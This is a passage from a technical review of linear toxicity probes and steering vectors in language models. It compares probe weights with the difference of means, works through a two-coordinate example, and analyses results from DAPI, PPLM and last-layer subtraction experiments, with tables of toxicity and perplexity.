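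The tokens closest to each vector also differ. Those closest to the single toxicity, insult and obscene vectors are swear words. Before the penalty, the threat vector's closest tokens included "murdering" and "decap" but also stray tokens such as "ThumbnailImage", which gave way to words such as "kill" and "stabbing" after it. The identity-hate vector's top tokens were "gays", "homosexuals", "homophobia" and "Jews" before the penalty, and "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT" after it. Cho and colleagues count this as a good match with the category, but most of these tokens name groups that people attack, and a vector that detected any mention of those groups would produce the same list. Dixon and colleagues had found the same pattern in the labels.

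At each step, their method (DAPI) compares the average activation of the text so far with the five vectors and subtracts the most similar one from the last-layer activation, adjusting the strength for each token. If every similarity is negative, it subtracts nothing. On the RealToxicityPrompts challenge set, the average toxicity score was 0.415 without steering, 0.224 with the single vector and 0.089 with DAPI. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.77 to 20.11 with the single vector but only to 18.78 with DAPI. Skipping the subtraction when every similarity is negative seems to explain most of that advantage, since perplexity rose to 21.90 when Cho and colleagues removed this rule.

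Having several vectors accounts for only part of the drop in toxicity from 0.224 to 0.089. With a fixed strength, the five vectors together lowered toxicity to 0.140. Removing the similarity penalty as well made almost no difference. When Cho and colleagues also removed the vector for uncategorised comments, toxicity rose to 0.274, so the vectors for the four named categories did worse on their own than the single general vector. Much of the reduction therefore depended on the fifth vector, whose top tokens are again largely swear words.

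They also sorted the prompts by the category in which Perspective scored them highest. The table gives the average toxicity of the outputs and, in brackets, the reduction, using a fixed strength for the category vectors.

| Category of prompt | No steering | Single vector | Category vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 (48%) | 0.213 (53%) |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 (47%) | 0.108 (71%) |
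| Identity hate | 0.465 | 0.315 (32%) | 0.139 (70%) |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 (41%) | 0.148 (72%) |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the single vector works for the common categories and fails for the rare ones. "Fails" is too strong for reductions of 32 and 41 percent, though the ordering fits their explanation that the training data contains too few threats and identity attacks. The insult row fits that explanation less well, because insults are common in the data and the category vectors still helped a lot. The obscene row is hard to interpret because the prompts in that category contain flirtation and sexually explicit text, while profanity is counted as insult. Jigsaw's raters may have used "obscene" differently.

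Subtracting the identity-hate vector, which points towards "lesbians" and "gays", makes those words less likely in friendly sentences as well as hostile ones. The average toxicity score may have fallen from 0.465 to 0.139 partly because the model stopped mentioning these groups, and the score can't distinguish that from mentioning them without hostility.

### Word-driven and context-driven toxicity

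*Aligned Probing* offers a reason why one direction should suit some kinds of toxicity better than others. It used Perspective's scores for six attributes on about 22,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts. To measure how much each attribute depends on single words, it scored every word of a prompt separately and subtracted the whole prompt's score from the highest word score. A positive difference means that one word alone scores higher than the whole prompt. The average difference was positive for profanity, sexually explicit text and general toxicity. It was around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats, so the context contributed at least as much as any single word.

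The same study then trained linear probes to predict these scores from activations averaged over a text's tokens. Across six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, general toxicity was easier to predict than context-dependent attributes such as threat. Probes predicted sexually explicit text best in the lower layers and identity attacks best at about layer 7, which is still far below the last layer that most Jigsaw probes use. Perspective's identity-attack scores seem to depend on context, whereas the DAPI vector, which was trained on Jigsaw labels, points mainly at the groups' names.

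*Aligned Probing* also skipped layers 2 to 10 of an OLMo model, one at a time, and found that the output usually became more toxic. The effect reached 16 points for profanity and was minor for threats. This is weak evidence about toxicity information in particular, because skipping a layer also removes everything else it computes.

Low probe scores for threats could have more ordinary causes. The average threat score in the dataset was only 0.04, which leaves a probe little variation to predict, and Perspective may rate threats less reliably. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes how the data affects probes for gender information. With the same language model, a probe scored an AUROC of 0.70 on a corpus where about seven in ten sentences mentioned no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a sample of a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions. Because the Jigsaw data contains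 so few threats, a threat probe's poor performance may be due more to the data than to the model.

### Tests that separate toxicity from its correlates

A more decisive approach is to change one thing about a text and see whether w·x changes. To test for bias about groups, researchers can fill a gap in a sentence with different group names. Any difference in w·x then comes from the name and its effect on the later tokens. A probe that tracked only toxicity would give nearly the same score to "I am a gay person, ask me anything" and "I am a tall person, ask me anything".

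Dixon and colleagues built 77,000 such examples from 51 identity terms, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half not. Their classifier, a convolutional neural network rather than a language model probe, had an AUROC of 0.952 on these sentences. They then added 4,620 training passages from Wikipedia articles that mentioned the over-represented terms neutrally, and the score rose to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, so the gain came from the neutral mentions and not from the extra data. The neutral passages hardly changed the AUROC on ordinary comments, which went from 0.960 to 0.959.

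A test of this kind has to compare scores across groups. If the word "gay" raises every sentence's score by the same amount, toxic sentences about gay people still rank above harmless ones about gay people, so the AUROC within that group stays high. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated classifier that has an AUROC of 0.93 within each of three groups but 0.79 on all three combined.

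Testing whether the probe responds to swearing or to hostility requires two kinds of comment pairs: one that adds a swear word without adding hostility, and one that adds hostility without a swear word. Sap and colleagues give an example close to the first kind, in which Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent. Pairing a toxic comment with a polite rewrite is a poor substitute, because the rewrite usually removes both the hostility and the swear words. This may partly explain why the probe that Palit and colleagues studied still relied on vocabulary after training on paired texts.

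ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups in which the hate is mostly implied, can test whether a probe responds to hostility without swearing. The replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard toxicity classifiers do worse on ToxiGen than on explicit hate. The information can still be present in a model's activations. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), a linear probe trained on ToxiGen and applied to NV-Embed, a text-embedding model, beat a fully fine-tuned smaller model by about 3 points of F1 and came within 2 points of a fine-tuned NV-Embed. But that probe was trained on implicit hate, and a probe trained on Wikipedia insults might learn a direction that misses it entirely.

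Transfer tests address this by training on one corpus and testing on another. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, classified posts by whether their activations were closer to the average for hateful examples or the average for the others. With a BERT model fine-tuned on explicit hate, this method reached an F1 of 61.5 on a corpus of implicit hate, compared with 73.8 when the model was fine-tuned on that corpus. Models fine-tuned on other datasets did worst on incitement, recognising only 40 to 58 percent of it. The examples they missed included calls to action phrased as neutral or even positive statements. Proskurina and colleagues also found that averages taken from one dataset could often replace those from another, but only in a model already fine-tuned on the target corpus, and an ordinary language model used with a Jigsaw probe has not had that fine-tuning.

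Probes for harmful requests can score well on one dataset and worse on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, well above the 0.73 of the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The study concludes that the probes respond to how harmful a prompt appears.

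A probe can lose accuracy on a new corpus even if it was doing more than counting words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed models for the kind of capability a user's request would need, and tested the probes on 220 requests written with misleading wording. The Llama 3.1 8B probe's accuracy fell from 94 to 60 percent, while a word-count classifier's fell from 83 to 39, so the probe was still using something besides the words. For a Jigsaw probe, the equivalent experiment would be to train it and a word-count classifier on the same Wikipedia comments, then compare their AUROC on ToxiGen.

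## Why the classifier's weights and the difference of means point different ways

Like correlates of toxicity, features with no connection to toxicity can turn w away from toxicity itself. A trained probe can put large weights on these features because they help it cancel out noise. The difference of means doesn't do this, so the two vectors can point in quite different directions even when researchers compute them from the same comments. Lee et al. and Yang et al. both take the probe's weights as the toxicity direction, while much of the work on steering uses a difference of means.

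### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before language model researchers did. They train linear classifiers on brain recordings, for example to tell which hand a person is imagining moving. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that such a classifier can give a small weight to a recording channel that carries the signal and a large weight to one that carries none of it, so a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

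A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data. A pattern describes how much each channel changes when the signal changes. For a toxicity probe, the channels are the coordinates of the residual stream, the filter is w, and the pattern is the average change in the activations as toxicity increases.

Haufe and colleagues proved that each linear filter has exactly one matching pattern, provided that whatever the pattern leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single signal, the pattern is

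a = Cov(x)·w / Var(w·x),

or, ignoring its length, a ∝ Cov(x)·w. Here Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. Each entry of Cov(x)·w is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's output. A coordinate that doesn't vary with the output therefore has a zero in the pattern, however large its weight in the filter.

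### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates. Let y be 1 for a toxic comment and −1 for a non-toxic one, with both equally common. Let n be normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of y. It could stand for some aspect of a comment's topic. The activations are

x₁ = y + 3n and x₂ = n.

The average activation is (1, 0) for toxic comments and (−1, 0) for non-toxic ones, so the class means differ only in x₁. But x₁ is a poor detector because its noise is three times as large as its signal. Classifying a comment as toxic whenever x₁ is positive would be correct only 63 percent of the time.

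The coordinate x₂ carries no information about toxicity, but it measures the noise exactly. Subtracting three times x₂ from x₁ gives

x₁ − 3x₂ = y + 3n − 3n = y,

so a probe with w = (1, −3) is always right. Its larger weight is on the coordinate that has nothing to do with toxicity. The cosine similarity between w and the difference of means is 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is an angle of about 72°.

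To recover the pattern, we need the covariance matrix. The variance of x₁ is 1 + 9 = 10, the variance of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 3. Therefore

Cov(x)·w = (10·1 + 3·(−3), 3·1 + 1·(−3)) = (1, 0),

which is the direction of the difference of means.

Suppose a researcher tries to make a non-toxic activation toxic by adding a multiple of w. Raising the probe's score from −1 to 1 requires a step of (0.2, −0.6). About 90 percent of the step's squared length is in x₂, and x₁ moves only a tenth of the distance between the class means. The step is equivalent to adding the full difference of means, (2, 0), and lowering n by 0.6, so it changes the comment's topic as well as its toxicity, and the topic change undoes most of the movement in x₁.

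### Why the conversion works, and when the vectors agree

The conversion is easiest to understand for a probe fitted by least squares. As *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* explains, least-squares weights are the covariance between the inputs and the label, normalised by the inputs' covariance with one another:

w = Cov(x)⁻¹·Cov(x, y).

Multiplying the least-squares weights by Cov(x) undoes the normalisation and gives the pattern, Cov(x, y). With labels of 0 and 1 and a proportion p of toxic comments, Cov(x, y) equals p(1 − p) times the difference of means, so the rarity of toxic comments in the Jigsaw data does not change the pattern's direction. Jigsaw probes use logistic regression rather than least squares, so their patterns match the direction of the difference of means only approximately.

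The filter and the pattern point the same way if all coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated. A strong L2 penalty during training also brings them closer together. With a penalty of strength λ, the least-squares solution uses Cov(x) + λI in place of Cov(x), where I is the identity matrix. In the two-number example, w then points along (1 + λ, −3). Its angle to the difference of means is 72° with no penalty, 56° with λ = 1 and 17° with λ = 9. A heavily penalised probe is therefore close to a difference of means, though it cancels less of the noise. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues don't report what penalty they used, if any, so it is hard to guess how far their vectors are from the difference of means.

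### The angle in real models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measured the angle between the two directions for 150 probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks and three layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted whether an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into a run where the model had to answer immediately, so these are not measurements of toxicity probes.

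| Median cosine similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Difference of means, least similar pair of five training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weights were about 73° and 77° from the pattern, close to the angle in the two-number example. The pattern accounts for only about 9 and 5 percent of the weights' squared length. The cosine similarities, about 0.3 and 0.2, are still far above the roughly 0.02 that random vectors would give in spaces of this size.

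The similarity of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference of means is less surprising, because the two would be identical for least-squares probes. It shows that logistic regression behaved much like least squares here.

The last two rows show how much each direction changes with the training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas, who ran the study, trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. In Llama, the weights from the two least similar runs were typically about 35° apart, even though any two runs shared three quarters of their training questions. The difference of means hardly changed. Many sets of weights can cancel noise about equally well, so a small change in the data can lead training to a different set.

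A search found no such measurement for a toxicity probe, so the angle for the Jigsaw probes is unknown. Measuring it would take little extra computation, because anyone who trains a probe already has the activations needed to compute Cov(x) and the class means. The angles for the reasoning probes are only a rough guide, because those probes had a different label, came from different models, and used activations from single tokens instead of an average over a whole comment.

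If the Jigsaw angle is similar, it would affect searches that use w to find toxic components inside a model. Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors of GPT-2 medium, the fixed vectors that its MLP neurons add to the residual stream, by their cosine similarity with w. In the two-number example, a value vector along (1, 0) adds exactly what distinguishes toxic comments but has a similarity of only 0.32, while one along (0, −1) adds only noise and has a similarity of 0.95. Ranking by similarity with the difference of means would reverse their order.

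The swear words at the top of most probes' token lists don't rule this out, because a vector's top tokens may account for little of its length.

### Which vector has more effect on the output

Which vector steers better depends on which directions the later layers use. The table compares two steps in the two-number example that each raise the probe's score by 2, the distance between the classes.

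| What a later layer reads | Effect of a step along w, (0.2, −0.6) | Effect of the difference of means, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | 2 |
| x₁ − 3x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | −0.6 | 0 |

If the later layer cancels the noise exactly as the probe does, both steps have the same effect. If it depends on x₁ alone, the step along the difference of means has ten times the effect of the step along w. If it depends only on x₂, the step along w changes the output even though the layer doesn't respond to toxicity. A researcher could easily mistake that change for evidence that the model was using toxicity information.

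In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of vector in Llama 2 models, using simple true and false statements such as ones placing a city in a country. They explain that if a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts the probe off the truth direction, away from the unrelated feature, to reduce interference. The same thing happens in the two-number example, where noise moves the activations along (3, 1) and w = (1, −3) is at right angles to that.

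Marks and Tegmark then intervened on the activations to make the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Differences of means classified new statements about as well as other probes, but had more influence on the models' answers. Marks and Tegmark measured this influence by how far an intervention shifted the model's preference between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE", where 0 meant no effect and 1 meant a shift as large as the normal gap between true and false statements.

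An earlier comparison, also about truthfulness, had the same result. In the 2023 paper *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues steered the outputs of selected attention heads with three kinds of direction: logistic regression weights, a difference of means, and a direction found without labels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that the difference of means worked best by a clear margin. In Bajwa and Poesio's own experiments, the difference of means also steered better for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, but a form of logistic regression steered better for sycophancy.

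These results make the difference of means a sensible first choice for steering, but they don't establish that it would work better for toxicity. Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets so that the statements varied little except in truth, whereas the Jigsaw comments vary in many ways besides toxicity. In the one attempt with toxicity covered here, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) computed a difference of means from ToxiGen but could not obtain a valid toxicity direction, because the model still refused to write toxic text after that vector was ablated.

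### Specifying a concept

To train a model not to depend on a concept, researchers need a vector that represents the concept itself. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that this vector should be the pattern. If a concept changes by an amount δ, the activations move by δ times the pattern, so a linear readout is unaffected by the concept only if its weights are at right angles to the pattern.

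A readout at right angles to the filter can still respond to toxicity, so checking that angle alone doesn't show that the readout ignores toxicity. In the two-number example, the readout 3x₁ + x₂ is at right angles to w = (1, −3), but it equals 3y + 10n, so it still changes with the toxicity y.

Fel and colleagues also describe the difference in terms of variance. Training a probe finds the direction that best predicts the label, even if the activations barely vary along it. The difference of means maximises predictive power (the squared correlation with the label) multiplied by variance. In the example, activations along the direction of w predict toxicity perfectly but have a variance of 0.1. Activations along (1, 0) have a squared correlation of 0.1 with toxicity but a variance of 10. The product is therefore 0.1 for w and 1 for (1, 0).

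Fel and colleagues tested the argument on an image model that had to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. In the training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They penalised the classifier for depending on a background direction, then measured its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With a frozen image model, accuracy was above 94 percent when the background direction was the difference of means, but only about 61 to 63 percent when it was the most purely predictive direction. Accuracy was about as high with directions that give variance somewhat more weight than the difference of means does, so the exact choice mattered less than avoiding the most purely predictive directions.

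The difference of means isolates a concept only if nothing else differs on average between the two groups. Fel and colleagues met this condition by showing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. Jigsaw's toxic comments contain more swearing than the non-toxic ones, so their difference of means includes a swearing component. This component may be larger than the one in w, because a classifier can give a correlate less weight when other features already separate the comments. Switching from w to the difference of means therefore removes the noise-cancelling weights but not the confounding.

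### Angles depend on the coordinates

The 72° angle depends on the units of the coordinates as well as on how the model represents toxicity. Suppose the model in the two-number example stored 10n in x₂ instead of n, and every later layer divided x₂ by 10 before using it. The model's outputs would be the same, but the perfect readout would now be x₁ − 0.3x₂, so w would be (1, −0.3), only 17° from the difference of means. A step along w that raised the probe's score by 2 would move x₁ by 1.8 instead of 0.2.

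The difference of means would still be (2, 0), and adding it would have the same effect on the output. More generally, the difference of means is a displacement between two sets of activations, so it changes along with the coordinates. The weights are a rule for turning activations into a score, so adding them to the activations treats this rule as a displacement. The result then depends on coordinates that the model's behaviour doesn't determine.

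Park, Choe and Veitch addressed a version of this problem in their 2023 paper *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They proposed replacing the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", chosen so that concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are at right angles. Under their assumptions, one such product for two vectors u and v in the unembedding space is

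⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ·Cov(γ)⁻¹·v,

where γ is the unembedding row of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

In their account, a concept has one vector for reading and another for writing. The reading vector comes from differences between unembedding rows, such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". Its dot product with the last activation indicates which of the two words the model favours. Multiplying the reading vector by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the writing vector, which researchers can add to the activation to change that concept without changing others.

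This resembles the conversion by Haufe and colleagues, since both use a matrix to turn a vector for reading into one for writing. But Cov(x) describes how activations vary across comments, while Cov(γ) describes how unembedding rows vary across the vocabulary, so the two conversions may not agree. Park, Choe and Veitch tested their method on concepts with clear word pairs, such as male and female or English and French. They did not test toxicity, which would be difficult to add because many insults have no neutral counterpart that differs only in toxicity.

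### When to use the weights

The classifier's weights are usually the better choice for detecting toxic comments. In the two-number example, they raise accuracy from 63 to 100 percent because they use x₂ to cancel the noise. Haufe and colleagues likewise point out in neuroscience that a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs accurate readings but not interpretable weights.

The advantage can disappear on new data. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ became independent but kept the same variances, subtracting 3x₂ would add noise instead of removing it. The probe's accuracy would fall to 59 percent, while x₁ alone would still give 63 percent. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by an inverse covariance matrix only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A Jigsaw probe that monitors a chatbot's output may not meet that condition,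 because the correlations among features in that text may differ from those in Wikipedia comments.

Converting the weights to a pattern also discards information about how the probe works. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* that the pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions. Two probes that use entirely different coordinates will have nearly the same pattern if their predictions are nearly the same.

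They demonstrated this by training two models to estimate people's ages from brain scans. One could use only a block around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and the other could use only one hemisphere. Both had errors within 6 percent of an unrestricted model's. The two models' patterns looked very similar and covered areas the models could not use. So the weights are better for finding out what a probe reads, and the pattern for finding out what differs between the classes.

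Like the weights, the difference of means doesn't show what the language model uses. In the two-number example, w and the difference of means would each stay the same even if every later layer ignored both coordinates.

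## Subtracting the direction at the last layer

Researchers also use steering to test whether a probe's direction affects what the model writes, because the probe's accuracy and weights are not evidence that it does. Most teams with a Jigsaw probe steer at the last layer, where it is easiest to intervene. The result is hard to interpret because so little of the model's computation comes after that layer.

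### Steering with a Jigsaw classifier in 2019

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), steered GPT-2 medium with a single-layer classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments. Like the later probes, the classifier takes the average of the model's final vectors over all tokens. PPLM uses it to change each layer's stored keys and values rather than to subtract a fixed vector. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through these keys and values.

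Before each new token, PPLM calculates which small change to these vectors, H, would most reduce the classifier's estimate of toxicity. It then takes a step in that direction:

ΔH ← ΔH + η·g/‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of log P(non-toxic) with respect to ΔH, and η is the step size. For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.02 per token, scaling the gradient separately in each layer. The model then recomputes its prediction from H + ΔH. Because the gradient runs back through the whole network, the change depends on the text so far and on how the model processes it.

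Dathathri and colleagues warn that such steps, on their own, soon produce text that scores well on the classifier but is unrealistic. PPLM therefore penalises changes that move the predictions far from the original model's, and mixes in some of the original model's probabilities.

"Plug and Play Language Models" tested its steering method, PPLM, on ten adversarial triggers, mostly nonsensical strings that make GPT-2 write racist text. For each trigger, volunteers judged 50 passages from the original model and 50 from the steered one. The share judged toxic fell from 63.6 percent to 4.6 percent, with a sharp drop for every trigger. The results on ordinary prompts were mixed.

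| Prompt | Toxic passages without PPLM | Toxic passages with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial triggers | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

None of the three changes on ordinary prompts was statistically significant. There were so few toxic passages to begin with that PPLM would have had to reduce them to about one or none to reach significance, so these results are weak evidence either way.

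The effect on the triggers is much too large to be chance, but PPLM may have either steered the model away from toxicity in particular or just disrupted the triggers. These strings come from a search for prompts with an extreme effect on the unmodified GPT-2, so almost any disturbance of the keys and values might weaken them. Dathathri and colleagues did not try random changes of the same size, which could have distinguished the two explanations.

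### Subtracting a fixed multiple of w

Later teams replaced the gradients with one fixed vector. At every token, they subtract the same multiple of w from the last-layer residual stream x,

x′ = x − αw,

and the model picks the next token using x′. This is much cheaper than PPLM because it needs no gradients.

Lee and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium with the RealToxicityPrompts challenge set. They chose α so that the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was close to that of a version fine-tuned with DPO, which lets a reader compare the two methods' toxicity scores at similar perplexity. Subtracting w lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.6. DPO lowered toxicity further, to 0.208, with a perplexity of 23.3.

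They also subtracted other vectors with similar effects on perplexity. Subtracting the value vector most similar to w lowered toxicity to 0.305, and subtracting the main direction shared by 128 such value vectors lowered it to 0.268, so w worked best of the three on GPT-2 medium. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Lee and colleagues added Llama-2-7B. On that model, subtracting w lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.256, but subtracting a single value vector lowered it to 0.171 at almost the same perplexity. They had found that value vector by searching for ones similar to w, so researchers can use a probe to find a better steering vector than the probe's own weights.

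Yang and colleagues ran the same test on four models, using Detoxify as the scorer. They report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which makes the increase look smaller than it is. For example, subtracting w from Gemma-2-2B raised log perplexity from 4.61 to 5.52, a difference of 0.91. Perplexity itself therefore rose to e^0.91, or about 2.5, times its original value. The table converts all of the results to such multiples.

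| Model | Source | Toxicity, no change | Toxicity, subtracting w | Toxicity, DPO | Perplexity multiple, subtracting w | Perplexity multiple, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Lee and colleagues | 0.453 | 0.245 | 0.208 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Llama-2-7B | Lee and colleagues | 0.359 | 0.256 | 0.138 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| GPT-2 medium | Yang and colleagues | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
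| Llama-3.1-8B | Yang and colleagues | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 2.18 | 2.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yang and colleagues | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.48 | 1.72 |
| Mistral-7B | Yang and colleagues | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 1.60 | 1.28 |

Subtracting w reduced toxicity in every model, by between 29 and 47 percent. DPO reduced it more each time, at a similar or lower cost in perplexity. (For Mistral, an appendix gives the DPO score as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which doesn't change the order.)

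Yang and colleagues say they chose α to preserve language quality, which is a fair description for GPT-2 medium but not for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. A perplexity multiple of 2.18 means that the model assigns the actual next token in Wikipedia text less than half the probability it did before steering, on a geometric average. Gemma's log perplexity before steering was 4.61, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 100, compared with 22 for GPT-2 medium, a smaller and much older model. The models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the measurement.

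Both teams also report F1, which measures how many words a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence shares with the original continuation. F1 barely changed in most cases, but it seems too coarse to be reassuring, since Gemma's fell only from 0.231 to 0.228 while its perplexity more than doubled.

A larger α reduces toxicity further and costs more, as Yang and colleagues found when they tried a second value for each model.

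| Model | α | Toxicity | Perplexity multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 30 → 40 | 0.310 → 0.250 | 1.12 → 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 3 | 0.335 → 0.267 | 2.18 → 4.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 → 5 | 0.260 → 0.251 | 2.48 → 2.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 → 7 | 0.350 → 0.319 | 1.60 → 2.39 |

The values of α aren't comparable across models, because a step's length is α‖w‖, and the length of w depends on the model and on how the team trained the probe. The relevant measure is the step's length relative to the length of x, which neither team reports.

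### A nearly fixed penalty on certain words

After the last layer, the model only normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding. Leaving normalisation aside for now, token t has the logit u_t·x, where u_t is its row of the unembedding matrix. Subtracting αw changes this to

u_t·(x − αw) = u_t·x − α(u_t·w).

The last term doesn't contain x, so each token gets a fixed penalty of α(u_t·w), whatever the text is about, or a bonus if the product is negative. Lee and colleagues give essentially the same algebra in an appendix to explain how a value vector promotes or suppresses particular tokens.

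Suppose the model is choosing among three tokens, and α is 30. The products with w are invented for the example.

| Token | Logit before | u_t·w | Penalty | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear word | 2.0 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 51% | 13% |
| First neutral word | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| Second neutral word | 1.0 | −0.01 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 19% | 39% |

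The odds of the swear word against the first neutral word fall by a factor of e^1.8, or about 6, as they would in any other text. But if the swear word's logit had been 6 instead of 2, its probability would have fallen only from 98 to 89 percent.

Yang and colleagues generated text by always taking the most likely token, so the intervention would replace the swear word in the first case but not in the second. The drop in the average toxicity score therefore depends partly on how often a swear word is only slightly more likely than a harmless alternative.

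Some of the continuations that Lee and colleagues print look like this. They come from subtracting the toxic value vector rather than w, but the algebra is the same. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original model ranked a swear word first and "work" second. After the subtraction, these two swapped places, and the model continued with "work. I've been working on this for a while". For "Holy", the top candidate changed from a swear word to "Cow". Only two of the original top five candidates remained for the first prompt, and only one for "Holy".

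The penalty also applies where a word is harmless. "Holes" is one of the tokens closest to w in GPT-2 medium, so subtracting w would make the word less likely even in a description of a golf course. The same algebra applies to DAPI, which also subtracts at the last layer, but it chooses among five sets of penalties and adjusts their size at each token.

Researchers also sort the products u_t·w when they read w with the logit lens. If the sorted list has swear words at the top, subtracting enough of w is almost bound to reduce swearing. The steering test also measures how much swearing a team can suppress before the text gets worse, but it isn't independent evidence about what w represents.

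Suppressing toxic words by subtracting w at the last layer is also not evidence that the model relies on w, because the earlier layers have already finished processing the current token. You could build a vector from the unembedding rows of some swear words, without training a probe or looking at any activations, and subtracting it would suppress those words in the same way. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both present the test as validating the vectors' role "in eliciting toxic outputs", but it shows only that subtracting w suppresses toxic words.

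A change after the last layer can affect later tokens only through the token the model picks. When the model processes the next token, attention uses keys and values computed inside the layers, which the subtraction doesn't change. Dathathri and colleagues changed the keys and values because later predictions depend on earlier text only through them.

### What normalisation changes

The penalty is not perfectly fixed because the model rescales x′ before multiplying it by the unembedding. Llama, Gemma and Mistral divide the vector by r, the root mean square of its entries, and multiply each entry by a learned weight. If r′ is the value of r after the subtraction, a token's new logit is

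(r/r′)·(old logit) − (α/r′)·(u_t·w),

where u_t now includes the learned weights. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the entries and adds a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.

The formula makes the penalty smaller where r′ is larger, so the penalty varies somewhat from one token position to the next. A large step can also weaken the influence of the original text. If αw is as long as x and at right angles to it, r′ is √2 times r, and all of the old logits shrink to 71 percent of their size, as do the differences between likely and unlikely words. With an extremely large α, the old logits would contribute almost nothing, and the model would make nearly the same prediction after every prompt.

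This helps explain the increase in perplexity. A penalty on swear words alone would hardly affect a model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which contains almost none. If swear words had 0.1 percent of the probability, removing them would leave slightly more probability for the other words, and perplexity would fall by about 0.1 percent. The large increases must come from shrinking logits and from penalties on ordinary tokens. Llama's list of top tokens includes "en", a common piece of longer words, so part of Llama's increase may come from penalizing such tokens.

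The results at different strengths provide a rough check of the fixed-penalty account. If the penalties were fixed, log perplexity would be a convex function of α, so each further increase in α would raise it by at least as much per unit as the one before. This holds for three of the four models. In Llama, for example, the first 2 units of α raised log perplexity by 0.39 each and the third raised it by 0.81. But in Gemma, the first 3 units raised it by about 0.30 each and the next 2 by only 0.06 each, which fixed penalties can't produce. The cause may be normalisation, or whatever made Gemma's perplexity so high in the first place.

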